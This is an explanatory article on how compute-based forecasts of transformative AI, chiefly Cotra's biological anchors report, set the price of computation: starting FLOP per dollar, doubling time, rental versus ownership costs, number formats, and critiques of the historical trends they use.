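# Hardware price-performance assumptions in compute-based forecasts of transformative AI

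## Why a forecast of AI dates needs a price for computing

A compute-based forecast of transformative AI estimates when someone will be able to afford the computation needed to train it. Transformative AI here means AI whose effect on the world would match that of the industrial revolution. Training adjusts a neural network's internal numbers to fit a very large set of examples. It consists almost wholly of arithmetic, and its cost grows with the size of the network and the amount of data. The forecaster has to estimate how much arithmetic the training would take, and then the year in which a company or a government could pay for it. That year depends on what computing costs now, how fast the cost falls and how long it can keep falling.

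Similar forecasts go back to at least the 1990s. As the researcher Ajeya Cotra told Filan in *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), writers such as Marvin Minsky and Ray Kurzweil would estimate the computing power of the human brain and extrapolate the falling price of computing. They expected human-level AI at about the time when a computer as powerful as a brain became cheap, at a price such as $1,000 or $10,000. Their dates mostly fell between 2010 and 2030. Cotra thought this was too early because, even with a computer that could run the brain's program, someone would still have to find that program. In machine learning, that search is training, which takes far more computation than running the finished system.

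### The biological anchors report

Cotra's *Forecasting Transformative AI from Biological Anchors*, posted as a draft in September 2020, first estimates how much computation the training would require, by analogy with brains and evolution, and then projects how much computation a developer could afford in each later year. Her probability of transformative AI by a given year is roughly the probability that the affordable amount has reached the requirement by then. She wrote the report for her employer, Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization that funds work on risks from AI. Open Philanthropy wanted to know whether transformative AI within ten to twenty years was plausible enough to change how much it spent on AI risk and how specific its bets could be. According to her later post *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, the report gave her about a 15% chance by 2036 and a median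 of about 2050. In the post that released the draft, Cotra (2020), *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that the numbers were "very much in flux" and that the conclusions were not yet Open Philanthropy's institutional view.

Cotra put most of her effort into estimating the requirement, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step on numbers stored in floating-point form. She asked how many FLOP it would take, with the algorithms of 2020, to train one model that would transform the world once many copies of it were running. Nobody had trained such a model, so she used six reference points, or anchors, from biology. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* describes each one. The lowest is the computation a human brain performs from birth to age 32, with a median of about 10²⁸ FLOP after adjustments. The highest is all the computation nervous systems performed over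 the course of evolution, with a median near 10⁴¹. Three anchors start from a neural network of roughly brain-like size and differ in how long the model has to act before it gets useful feedback (medians of about 10³², 3 × 10³⁴ and 10³⁷). The last, at about 10³³, takes its number of adjustable parameters from the size of the human genome. Cotra weighted the six and reserved 10% of the probability for the possibility that all of them are much too low. The resulting distribution spans more than twenty orders of magnitude.

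The affordability half is simpler to write down:

**affordable training compute in year Y = dollars spent on the training run × FLOP per dollar in year Y**

Algorithmic progress comes in on the other side. Better methods let researchers reach the same result with less arithmetic, so they lower the requirement and leave the budget alone. Training becomes affordable in the first year in which

**dollars × FLOP per dollar ≥ requirement with 2020 algorithms ÷ algorithmic improvement since 2020**

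*Transformative AI and Compute* (Heim, 2021) moves the last term to the other side and multiplies all three trends together. The product is usually called effective compute, or computation measured in units of what a FLOP could achieve in 2020.

Besides a price trend, Cotra assumed that spending on the most expensive training run starts at $1 billion in 2025 and doubles about every two years until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the largest national economy. After that, it can grow only as fast as that economy. Cotra also assumed that the computation needed for training halves every two to three and a half years until it reaches a limit that differs from anchor to anchor.

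Because the terms multiply, a factor of ten in any of them has the same effect as a factor of ten in any other. *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky's 2021 summary for lay readers, put the cost of training a brain-sized model on the hardest human tasks at roughly a million trillion dollars at the prices of the day, far more than all the wealth in the world. Higher spending can cover only part of that gap. Going from $1 billion to around $1 trillion, where Cotra's cap on spending eventually lands, yields three factors of ten, while her projection for hardware prices yields more than six. Spending grows a little faster in the early years, but the falling price of computation contributes more over the century.

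### Operations, speeds and prices

FLOP is an amount of computation. FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, is a speed. The two are easy to confuse, since many writers use "FLOPS" for both. The brain makes a convenient example. Cotra's central estimate, which she took from a report by her colleague Joe Carlsmith, is that a brain performs the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Thirty years contain about 10⁹ seconds, so a brain gets through about 10²⁴ FLOP on the way to adulthood. (This is the raw sum. The median of 10²⁸ for the lifetime anchor is much higher because Cotra adjusted it, among other things for the tendency of human designs to be less efficient than evolved ones.)

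The same multiplication works for chips once the advertised peak speed is adjusted for utilization, the share of that peak a training run achieves. Real runs never reach the peak because the chip spends part of its time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. A chip with a peak of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s that runs for a day at one-third utilization performs 10¹⁴ × 86,400 ÷ 3, or about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

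The chips in question are accelerators, which are built for the parallel arithmetic of AI. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit, or GPU. Heim explains that engineers designed GPUs to draw images, which requires multiplying large grids of numbers. The partial results do not depend on one another, so a GPU can calculate many of them at once. Training a neural network consists largely of the same operation. Google's tensor processing unit, or TPU, is less flexible than a GPU but more efficient at this kind of work.

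Speed also depends on the number format, meaning how many bits the chip uses to store each number. Older scientific software typically used 32 or 64 bits. AI developers have found that training works with much less precise numbers, and they have moved to 16 bits and partly to 8 or even 4. Halving the bits often lets the same chip do about twice as many operations each second. A historical trend that compares an old chip at 32 bits with a new one at 16 therefore combines the improvement in hardware with the change of format, and a forecaster has to decide whether to count both.

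Price-performance is how much computation a dollar buys. It can be measured in FLOP/s per dollar, which is a chip's speed divided by its purchase price, or in FLOP per dollar, which is the measure used in the affordability formula. Converting the first to the second requires the chip's useful life and utilization. For example, using invented round numbers, a chip with a peak of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and a price of $10,000 provides 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar. If it runs for two years at one-third utilization, it performs about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, or about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar of its price. Spreading the purchase price over the chip's working life in this way gives the amortized cost, which excludes electricity, buildings and networking. A forecaster can also start from the hourly rent that cloud companies charge, which already includes those costs and the company's profit.

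Forecasters usually state the rate of improvement as a doubling time, the number of years FLOP per dollar takes to double. The price of a fixed amount of computation halves in the same time, so the "price halving time" is the same number. If the doubling time is T years, FLOP per dollar grows by a fraction 2^(1/T) − 1 per year and takes 3.32 × T years to increase tenfold.

| Doubling time (years) | Growth in FLOP per dollar, per year | Years per factor of ten | Gain over 25 years |
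|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 59% | 5.0 | about 100,000× |
| 2 | 41% | 6.6 | about 5,800× |
| 2.5 | 32% | 8.3 | about 1,000× |
| 3 | 26% | 10.0 | about 320× |
| 4 | 19% | 13.3 | about 76× |

Small differences in the left-hand column produce large ones in the right-hand column. Lengthening the doubling time from 2.5 years to 4 reduces the growth in computation per dollar over 25 years by more than a factor of ten. Readers can also mistake one trend for two, because growth of 32% a year in computation per dollar is the same as a price fall of 24% a year (1 ÷ 1.32 is about 0.76).

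### The three hardware inputs

Cotra's best-guess spreadsheet contains three entries for hardware:

- **Starting value:** 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar in 2025, also written 4e17, which she based on the rental price of an Nvidia GPU.
- **Rate:** the price of computation halves every 2.5 years, a compromise between a slow recent trend and a faster, older one.
- **Ceiling:** at most 10²⁴ FLOP per dollar by 2100.

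Dollars are those of 2020. Until the approach to the ceiling slows things down, the three entries amount to

**FLOP per dollar in year Y ≈ 4 × 10¹⁷ × 2^((Y − 2025) / 2.5)**

which gives about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ in 2030 and 2.6 × 10¹⁹ in 2040.

With the assumed budget of $1 billion, a developer in 2025 could buy 10⁹ × 4 × 10¹⁷ = 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The median of the lifetime anchor requires 25 times as much. The middle one of the three neural network anchors requires 75 million times as much, before accounting for better algorithms.

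Cotra considered the hardware forecasts "the most likely to be knowably mistaken" of all the quantitative estimates in her report. Hadshar quotes the relevant passages in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, which compares the report's assumptions with those of a forecasting tournament. Other estimates in the report were much more uncertain in absolute terms, but nobody could quickly do much about that. People in the semiconductor industry, however, regularly write detailed forecasts of how much computation a given sum will buy, and Cotra had neither read any of them nor interviewed a hardware expert on the question. She called her figures "unusually unstable" and expected that one conversation with such an expert could easily change her mind. In a 2022 update, she raised the starting value almost tenfold, to 3.8 × 10¹⁸, and brought her median date forward to 2040.

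I think this is consistent with her interview with Filan, even though she named algorithmic progress there as the worst of her estimates outside the anchors and the one about which "we know the least".

 Hardly anyone had collected data on algorithms, whereas the data on hardware existed and she had not yet gone through them.

The caveats also apply more strongly to later years. Cotra considered the hardware forecast most solid out to about 2040 and "substantially more murky" after that. In her forecast, computation per dollar rises by a little under two orders of magnitude between 2025 and 2040. The ceiling is more than six orders of magnitude above the starting value, so over two-thirds of the assumed improvement, measured in orders of magnitude, comes after 2040.

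Cotra ran a simulation to carry her uncertainty about the training requirement through to the final probabilities, but she entered a single value for each year for hardware prices, spending and algorithms. The model's probabilities therefore treat the assumed path of prices as certain. Barnett (2022), in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, made this his main objection to a report that he otherwise called the most useful he had seen on the subject. He argued that properly allowing for error would make the range of dates much wider. Cotra had expected many readers to know more about these trends than she did, and she gave them a template spreadsheet for entering their own numbers.

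## Setting the starting value: how much computation a dollar buys

Every year in Cotra's price path is a multiple of the starting value, so an error there carries through until the ceiling takes over. At her halving time of 2.5 years, a starting value that is too low by a factor of two makes every later price arrive 2.5 years late. The calculation has four steps:

1. Take the chip's peak speed in FLOP/s, in the number format the training run will use.
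2. Multiply by utilization to get the speed a real run achieves.
3. Multiply by the number of seconds the buyer pays for.
4. Divide by what those seconds cost.

For a rented chip the natural unit is an hour, or 3,600 seconds:

**FLOP per dollar = peak FLOP/s × utilization × 3,600 ÷ rent per hour**

### Renting a V100

Cotra's reference chip was the V100, an Nvidia data-center GPU that Nvidia rates at 125 trillion FLOP/s for 16-bit arithmetic. She assumed that a training run would achieve a third of this. In a passage that Hadshar quotes, she put the rent at about $1 an hour. That gives

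1.25 × 10¹⁴ × ⅓ × 3,600 ÷ $1 = 1.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar.

Cotra's spreadsheet starts in 2025, at 4 × 10¹⁷. The price halves twice between 2020 and 2025, which implies a 2020 value of 10¹⁷. The two results differ by a factor of 1.5, or about a year and a half of progress at her assumed rate. She probably rounded to the nearest power of ten, though a rent of $1.50 would also explain the difference.

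### Owning the same chip

When a company buys its chips, there is no hourly rate to look up, so the forecaster has to calculate one from the purchase price. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) does this for models that were among the ten most compute-intensive at their release. It starts with the price of the chip and marks it up twice. The first markup covers the rest of the server, which includes ordinary processors, memory and links to the neighboring chips. Comparing the price of Nvidia's eight-GPU servers with eight times the price of a single GPU gives a factor of 1.69 for the V100 and 1.66 for its successor, the A100. The second markup covers the equipment that joins the servers into a cluster, which is about 19% of the total cost and so multiplies the price by a further 1.23.

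They then charge the training run for the value the hardware loses while the run occupies it. Better chips keep arriving, so they let the value fall by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, which is 28% in the first year. For new hardware, the hourly cost is approximately

**chip price × server factor × network factor × 0.32 ÷ 8,760 + electricity**

where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year and 0.32 is the yearly rate of loss at the moment of purchase (0.14 × ln 10). The effect is much like writing off the cluster over three years.

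*When we pay for AI cloud compute*, a blog post on the economics of GPU rental, puts the price of a V100 at around $10,000. Including the chip's share of the server and network raises the cost to about $20,800, which depreciates by 77 cents an hour. The chip draws up to 300 watts, so electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour adds 3 cents an hour, and cooling adds a little more. The total is roughly 80 cents an hour, which works out to 1.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. Two years later, the hardware is worth 52% of its original cost and the hourly cost has fallen to about 45 cents, so a dollar buys 3.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

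The blog post also gives the usual rent of a V100 as $2 to $3 an hour, which works out to only 5 to 7.5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per dollar. Starting values for the same chip can therefore differ by almost a factor of seven without any arithmetic error. Cotra's $1 an hour is somewhere in the middle.

Cottier and colleagues also calculated training costs from cloud rental prices, and got figures about twice as high on average. They recommend the ownership-based estimates for the largest models, whose developers mostly own their hardware or rent it on private terms. Both methods gave similar growth rates, with training costs rising 2.4-fold a year by one and 2.5-fold by the other. The choice of method therefore affects the starting value considerably but the trend very little, as long as the forecaster uses the same method throughout.

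One easy mistake with the ownership version is to charge a training run for the whole cluster. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, cost $800 million to acquire, while the run cost about $40 million in hardware depreciation and energy. Dividing GPT-4's training compute by the full purchase cost would understate FLOP per dollar by a factor of twenty, because the hardware could still be used after the run.

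The other mistake is to confuse utilization in Cotra's sense with the share of hours in which a chip is busy at all, which data center operators also call utilization. An owner pays for idle hours too, so a cluster that is idle a fifth of the time costs 25% more per useful hour. Someone who uses the "100% utilization" from a rental comparison in step 2 will overstate the result two- or threefold.

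### The 2022 correction

Cotra gave three reasons for raising her starting value in 2022, each with a rough size:

| | 2020 report | 2022 update | Gain in FLOP per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | V100 | A100 | 2–3×, taken as 2.5× |
| Price | about $1 an hour | what large companies pay | 2–3×, taken as 2.5× |
| Utilization | about one-third | about one-half | 1.5× |
| Together | | | about 9.4× |

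Multiplying 4 × 10¹⁷ by 9.4 gives about 3.8 × 10¹⁸, her new value for 2025. She left the halving time at 2.5 years, so the change moved the whole price path about eight years earlier. With her ranges, the multiplier could be as low as 2 × 2 × 1.5 = 6 or as high as 3 × 3 × 1.5 = 13.5, which would put the 2025 value between 2.4 × 10¹⁸ and 5.4 × 10¹⁸.

The change of chip was partly due to timing. Cotra wrote in 2022 that the V100 had been the most advanced publicly available chip when she used it, but was becoming outdated, so its price-performance was representative of 2018 or 2019. The A100 came out in 2020. Her 2020 report mentions that a technical adviser told her the A100 was substantially more powerful than the V100, but she used this as evidence about the rate of improvement and did not change the starting value. Price-performance rises in steps with each new generation of chips, so a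 starting value taken just before a launch can be a whole generation too low. Fitting a line through several generations and taking the starting value from that line would reduce this error.

The increase in utilization is the least controversial of the three. Cotra said that one-third was in line with what developers were achieving when she wrote the report, and that they had since improved.

The discount is harder to judge. Using it is right in principle, because the forecast concerns the world's largest training runs, which only very large customers pay for. But she estimated it from the rental price of a V100 and then applied it to an A100. Nvidia rates the A100 at 312 trillion FLOP/s in the 16-bit format, 2.5 times the V100's speed, so the first factor is a gain per dollar only if the two chips cost the same per hour. At half its peak speed, an A100 performs 5.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in an hour,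 so the corrected 2020 value of 9.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar implies that an A100 rents for 60 cents an hour.

Under the ownership formula, 60 cents an hour corresponds to a price of $7,000 to $8,000 for a new A100. That is less than the $10,000 for a V100, an older and much slower chip. A favored customer might have got such a deal, or a company might spread the cost over more than three years, but the correction still looks somewhat generous for 2020. The rounding works in the opposite direction, since Cotra applied her factors to 10¹⁷ instead of the 1.5 × 10¹⁷ that the V100 arithmetic gives. Without the rounding, the value for 2025 would have been 5.6 × 10¹⁸.

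The new figure is still better than the old one, since all three corrections raise the estimate and even the lowest combination raises it sixfold. But a starting value of this kind seems accurate to within a factor of two or three at best, which at Cotra's rate means an error of three or four years in either direction.

### Whose price

The 2022 correction replaced an ordinary customer's price with a large buyer's. Hadshar attributes most of the gap between Cotra's new value and the lower one from the forecasting tournament to the same difference, since the tournament's organizers had asked for a chip's retail price at its release. Retail prices are attractive for measuring a trend because they are public and easy to compare across years, but they overstate what the largest developers pay.

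Cloud rental prices are just as easy to find, but they change with demand. Latent Space's *$2 H100s* reports that the H100, the chip that followed the A100, first rented for about $4.70 an hour, rose to more than $8 when startups were rushing to train models, and later fell to about $2. FLOP per dollar therefore changed more than fourfold while the chip stayed the same. A forecaster who uses a price from a shortage will overestimate the price of computation, and one who uses a price from a glut may mistake the end of a bubble for technical progress. An average over several years, or a long-term contract price, is safer.

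Two providers that charge the same hourly rate can deliver different amounts of training per dollar, because customers also pay for hours lost to outages, setup and debugging. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, notes that this lost time may differ greatly between providers.

Google designs its own TPUs and does not sell the ones it uses, so they have no market price. Cottier and colleagues estimated their cost in two ways. For the fourth generation, they put the manufacturing cost of a chip at about $2,200 and the price of an equivalent GPU at about $12,100. They took the geometric mean, about $5,200, because the first figure leaves out research and development while the second includes a chip seller's markup. For chips that are on sale, Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* suggests subtracting Nvidia's profit margin from the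 retail price to get a lower bound on hardware cost. This bound is useful if the forecaster expects competition to reduce the margin, but nobody outside Nvidia could buy at that price in the starting year.

A forecaster also has to choose between the best chip on the market and the chips that people buy. Epoch AI finds that the average AI chip sold offers less performance per dollar than the best one available, because most spending goes to Nvidia, which charges relatively high margins. For the largest training run, the relevant chip is one that a developer can get in very large numbers and has the software to use, rather than the best or the average chip.

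In the tournament, five of the eight forecasters on one team used faulty data, according to a summary that Hadshar quotes. Many relied on an outdated Wikipedia article that omitted Nvidia's dedicated AI hardware, so they predicted future prices worse than those the industry had already reached.

### One chip or a whole cluster

On average, accelerators account for 44% of the hardware and energy costs that Cottier and colleagues calculated for large training runs. The rest of the server makes up 29%, the network 17% and energy 9%. Dividing a chip's speed by its price alone therefore gives more than twice the FLOP per dollar that you would get by including these other costs. Cottier and colleagues' total excludes the building, its staff and interest on loans. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports a 2026 model of a one-gigawatt data center in which servers make up 60% of the total cost of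 ownership.

The speed also has to be that of the whole cluster. *Transformative AI and Compute* explains that ten GPUs with a peak of 10 trillion FLOP/s each deliver less than 100 trillion in practice, partly because the work rarely divides evenly among them. Heim therefore recommends measuring hardware by how fast it completes standard AI workloads rather than by its specified peak. A utilization figure from a real training run on thousands of chips serves much the same purpose, but one from a test on a single chip will usually be too high.

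The price of a FLOP should exclude researchers' salaries. Cottier and colleagues found that staff pay, including shares, made up 29% to 49% of the cost of developing four well-known models, but Cotra's $1 billion budget covers only the computation in one training run. The price should exclude the cost of experiments that precede the final run for the same reason.

### What counts as an operation

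The number format can matter more than all of these choices. The V100 reaches 125 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits, about eight times its speed of about 16 trillion at 32 bits. Several of the best-known data series use the slower 32-bit format to allow comparison with older chips. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) charts theoretical peak speed at 32 bits, divided by the purchase price alone, and warns that AI training typically uses faster, less precise formats. Anyone who takes a starting value from such a chart has to convert it to the format used in training.

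The errors can also cancel. Suppose a forecaster multiplies the V100's 32-bit speed by three years of full-speed use and divides by the bare chip's $10,000 price. Using the 32-bit speed makes the result eight times too low, while leaving out utilization, the server and the network makes it about six times too high. The result is 1.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, the same as in Cotra's rental calculation. When two estimates agree, that is only weak evidence that they are right unless both count the same things.

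A 32-bit series understates the A100's improvement for neural networks. Nvidia designed the chip to speed up their 16-bit arithmetic and raised 32-bit speed only from its predecessor's roughly 16 trillion operations per second to 19.5 trillion. Cotra's factor of 2.5 for the A100 would shrink to less than 1.3 in a 32-bit series.

Specification tables also contain mistakes. When Epoch AI assembled data on 470 GPUs, it found 20 that were listed as about sixty times slower at 16 bits than at 32 bits, although every other GPU was at least as fast at 16 bits. It dropped the 16-bit figures as probable errors and used 32-bit speeds throughout. Nvidia's own tables are easy to misread because, for the A100 and later chips, they include a second, doubled speed that applies only when half the numbers are zero in a certain pattern, which is seldom the case in training.

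The right number format for an AI forecast is the one that developers used for large training runs in the starting year, which in 2020 was mostly 16 bits. With a 16-bit starting value, the forecaster can count a later move to 8 bits as part of the growth in FLOP per dollar. Counting that move when the starting value already assumes 8 bits would mistakenly double the result.

Neural networks mostly multiply two numbers and add the product to a running total. Heim notes that some writers count this pair as one operation and others as two. Nvidia counts two operations in its peak speeds. Cotra also counts two when she relates a network's size to its computation, with one multiplication and one addition per parameter in a simple network, so her price and her requirement use the same counting method. A forecast that takes the requirement from one author and the price from another could be off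 by a factor of two if they count differently, and the units would not reveal the error.

### Which dollars

Inflation matters less. Cotra's figures are in 2020 dollars, the tournament used 2021 dollars, and Our World in Data uses 2024 dollars. US consumer prices rose by roughly a quarter between 2020 and 2025, so a rental price of $2 in 2025 is about $1.60 in 2020 dollars, and the adjustment raises FLOP per dollar by about a quarter. At Cotra's rate of improvement, that is less than a year of progress. The budget has to be in the same year's dollars as the price, or the adjustment makes the estimate worse.

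### A bet that nobody could settle

A proposed bet on the forum LessWrong shows how much depends on these definitions. A user called habryka offered $1,000 at even odds that the price of computation would keep halving every two to three years, then simplified the bet to halving faster than every three years for the next six years. The offer mistakenly described "flops/$" as going down, when habryka evidently meant the price. The other user, Jacob, was willing in principle but first wanted to define FLOP, the eligible chips and the method of calculating prices, preferably using a standard rental price that included power.

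They never agreed on terms, so the bet did not happen. By the time someone asked about it later, the H100 was replacing the A100, and Jacob thought the H100's price had risen in proportion to its speed, so that FLOP per dollar had barely improved. He regretted not taking the bet, provided it would have covered only the flagship GPUs most teams were using to train large models. But his original argument was about Moore's law, the long-run increase in the number of transistors that fit on a chip, and FLOP per dollar can keep rising for a while after that increase stops.

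Price-performance that doubles every three years quadruples over the six years of the bet. The rental price of an H100 changed by more than a factor of four between the shortage and the glut, so the outcome could have depended on when the two bettors looked up the price.

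## Choosing the doubling time from past price trends

An error in the doubling time, unlike one in the starting value, grows with the length of the forecast. If a forecaster assumes 2.5 years and the true figure is 3.5, the forecast overstates computation per dollar about threefold after 15 years, sevenfold after 25 and fiftyfold after 50.

The usual way to get a rate from history is to collect the release date, speed and price of many chips, divide speed by price, and fit a straight line to the logarithm of the result:

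**log₁₀(FLOP/s per dollar) = a + b × year**

The slope b is the number of orders of magnitude gained per year, and the doubling time is 0.301 ÷ b. A slope of 0.12, for example, means a doubling time of 2.5 years. Choosing the data is harder than fitting the line, because the slope depends on the years covered, on whether the data include every chip or only those with the best price-performance, on the number format, and on whether the prices are launch prices or later retail prices. The studies available in 2020 gave doubling times of about 1.2 to 5 years.

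### The long record

Forecasters had often assumed that computing gets ten times cheaper every four years. That figure appears in *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) by the research group AI Impacts, which compared four earlier datasets and concluded that computing power per dollar had grown at roughly this rate for 25 years. Two of the datasets, one by the economist William Nordhaus and one by Luke Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber, were not fully independent because both drew largely on figures that the roboticist Hans Moravec had collected. Another was a Wikipedia table whose price for 2015 was less than a tenth of any price AI Impacts could find.

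In data going back to the 1940s, computing power per dollar grew tenfold every five to six years when measured in instructions per second, and every 7.7 years (95% confidence interval 6.5 to 9.2) when measured in FLOP/s. The FLOP/s figure comes from Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, who had hundreds of entries from before 1990, compared with two in the Wikipedia table. It is also the relevant figure for a forecast in FLOP, and it implies a doubling time of 2.3 years, only slightly shorter than Cotra's 2.5. The version of the fast historical trend with a tenfold gain every four years implies a doubling time of 1.2 years.

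Economists who study computer prices find a similar spread. Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, reports that early studies found quality-adjusted prices falling by 15% to 30% a year, and later ones found 25% to 45%. The later range corresponds to doubling times of 1.2 to 2.4 years.

### A slower decade

AI Impacts (2017) checked whether computing prices were still falling as fast as the group had estimated in 2015. It looked only at GPUs, which offered more computation per dollar than ordinary processors, rented cloud machines or supercomputers. It first took theoretical peak speeds at 32-bit precision from Wikipedia, along with what seemed to be launch prices. In these data, the price of computation on the best-value GPUs fell tenfold every 10 to 16 years, which means performance per dollar doubled every 3.0 to 4.8 years.

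The second dataset came from Passmark, a company that runs its own speed tests and publishes lists of the GPUs that score highest per dollar. AI Impacts used archived copies of these lists to reconstruct how scores per dollar had changed. It tracked the 95th percentile, which doubled every 3.7 years, because the very top entries fluctuated and probably included errors. Neither dataset showed any further slowing between 2011 and 2017, so the slower rate seems to have applied throughout that period.

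In a blog post about the investigation, Grace (2017) called the data "a real mess" and explained why a short trend is harder to measure than a long one. Over 75 years, computing power per dollar rose by something like 14 orders of magnitude, so a factor-of-two error at either end hardly changes the slope. At a factor of ten every 12 years, six years of progress amount to only half an order of magnitude. In a simple before-and-after comparison over those six years, a factor-of-two error in the first or last price could change the measured rate to a factor of ten every 7.5 years or every 30 years.

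AI Impacts also noted that its checking was biased, because it looked for mistakes when a result seemed unbelievable and so was more likely to miss mistakes that gave believable results. The slowdown is still fairly credible, because theoretical speeds and Passmark's tests gave nearly the same rate. But neither dataset measured speed on neural networks, and the choice of measure could matter a lot. In the Wikipedia data, for example, 64-bit speed per dollar got worse over five years, probably because manufacturers were giving up 64-bit speed to get more at 32 bits. A forecaster who looked only at 64-bit performance would have concluded that progress had stopped.

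### Three rates from one set of GPUs

Price per FLOPS was also starting to fall at different rates for 32-bit and 16-bit computation. In AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020), Asya Bergal used more than 38,000 prices that Passmark had recorded for 352 GPUs, apparently from Amazon, Newegg and eBay. She discarded the cheapest 5% of offers in each period, which were often for a few units on sale, and followed the best remaining price. Price per FLOPS was falling tenfold about every 17 years at 32 bits and about every 10 years at 16 bits.

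A third measure counted only 16-bit fused multiply-adds, which combine the multiplication and addition common in neural networks into one step. Nvidia had recently added special circuits for this, called Tensor Cores, to some of its GPUs. On this measure, price-performance improved tenfold in only about five years.

Tensor Cores accounted for about half an order of magnitude of improvement. Total improvement over the five years of data was about one order of magnitude, so without Tensor Cores the rate would have been close to a factor of ten per decade, as in the ordinary 16-bit series. Bergal suspected that the 16-bit trends were faster partly because manufacturers were giving more of each chip's area to 16-bit arithmetic. They can do this only until most of the chip is devoted to it.

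The 32-bit trend was also faster with launch prices than with shop prices, at a factor of ten in about 12.5 years. Bergal preferred shop prices because people actually paid them and because they capture older GPUs getting cheaper. Cryptocurrency miners had pushed prices up in 2017, but leaving out the data after 2016 hardly changed the 32-bit result. Bergal's launch-price data contained no GPU that beat the 2017 minimum of 3 cents per billion FLOP/s at 32 bits. AI Impacts offered $20 on Facebook to anyone who could find one, and nobody claimed it. The best launch price per FLOP/s had also been flat between 2009 and 2011, so a few flat years could not establish that progress had ended.

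| Hardware and period | Years per factor of ten | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Computers since the 1940s, instructions per second | 5–5.6 | 1.5–1.7 |
| Computers since the 1940s, FLOP/s | 7.7 | 2.3 |
| Computers, 25 years to about 2015 | 4 | 1.2 |
| Cheapest GPUs to 2017, 32 bits | 10–16 | 3.0–4.8 |
| GPUs 2011–2020, 32 bits, shop prices | 17 | 5.1 |
| GPUs 2015–2020, 16 bits, shop prices | 10 | 3.0 |
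| GPUs 2015–2020, 16-bit fused multiply-add, shop prices | 5 | 1.5 |

### Why Cotra chose 2.5 years

Moore's law, which Cotra took to mean a doubling every one to two years, described growth reasonably well until the mid-2000s. From about 2008 to 2018, the effective FLOP that a dollar could buy doubled only every three to four years. She gave three reasons for choosing a doubling time between the two.

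Cotra saw a case for the slower trend, because recent data are usually more informative than old data and the slowdown probably reflected diminishing returns in chip manufacturing. But the faster trend had lasted much longer and had continued through more than one change of hardware technology, and she did not think it made sense to extrapolate one slow decade over a period several times as long. The gain from the V100 to the A100 that her technical adviser had described also seemed to fit a doubling time of 2 to 2.5 years better than one of 3.5.

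Cotra's figure of 2.5 years is the midpoint between 1.5 and 3.5 years, although she did not say she calculated it this way. Averaging the growth rates instead would give about 2.1 years, because the faster trend contributes more doublings. Measured by growth rate, her figure gives about 30% weight to the old trend and 70% to the recent one, which is more cautious than "halfway between" suggests.

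The strength of the second reason depends on whether a slow period has ever given way to a faster one, which has happened at least once. In Nordhaus's older data, which AI Impacts summarizes, computing power per dollar grew by less than 30% a year in the 1960s and 1970s (a doubling time of more than 2.6 years) and by about 80% a year from 1980 (a doubling time of 1.2 years). Sandberg and Bostrom also found a slowdown followed by an acceleration, though they placed the slow period in the 1970s and 1980s. Someone who had extrapolated the slow years in the late 1970s would have been far too pessimistic about the rest of the century. But chipmakers in 1980 could still shrink transistors easily for decades, and the precedent is weaker if today's chipmakers cannot.

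The A100 is poor evidence for a long-run rate because it provides only a single comparison between two products, launched by Nvidia about three years apart. If the newer chip offers 2.5 times as much computation per dollar, the implied doubling time is 2.3 years. Cotra later gave a range of two to three times, which implies a doubling time of 1.9 to 3 years. At 32 bits, speed rose by less than a factor of 1.3, which implies a doubling time of about eight years or more if the chips' prices were equal.

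### Barnett's objection

In *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*, Matthew Barnett argued that Cotra assumed a speed-up she had not explained. If prices had recently been halving every 3.5 years, her forecast of a halving every 2.5 years required hardware to improve faster than it had in the past decade, and to keep doing so for about 50 years. He found her argument from the longer trend weak and the one from the A100 "particularly weak". He expected prices to halve every three to four years, or more slowly as chips approached physical limits.

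Barnett attributed the slowdown mainly to the end of Dennard scaling, the rule that a smaller transistor uses proportionally less power. This had allowed each generation of chips to run faster without getting hotter. After it broke down in the 2000s, the speed of a single processor core grew much more slowly. He also pointed to the list of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, where growth had slowed. Both points matter less for AI than for computing in general. GPUs gain speed mostly by doing more operations at once, so a limit on core speed affects them less. The supercomputer list ranks total speed on a 64-bit test rather than FLOP per dollar.

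Barnett's figure of 3.5 years came from Median Group, a research group that collected GPU prices in 2018. Epoch AI, however, lists the result of the same work as a doubling every 1.5 years. Epoch AI also says it found problems in Median Group's estimates, which Median Group then corrected. A correction from 1.5 to 3.5 years would explain the conflict, though neither Epoch AI nor Barnett describes one.

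Barnett put about 20% on the hypothesis that price-performance would "robustly get faster" over 20 years and then hold that pace for another 30, and concluded that there was about an 80% chance that the report's hardware milestones were too optimistic. That conclusion depends on his baseline. If the recent doubling time was 2.5 years, meeting the milestones would require no acceleration. Even from a baseline of 3.5 years, they could be met without a lasting acceleration. A few large early gains followed by slower progress could reach Cotra's price for, say, 2040, and so could a higher starting value like the one she adopted later that year. His 80% is best read as his probability that a lasting acceleration would not happen.

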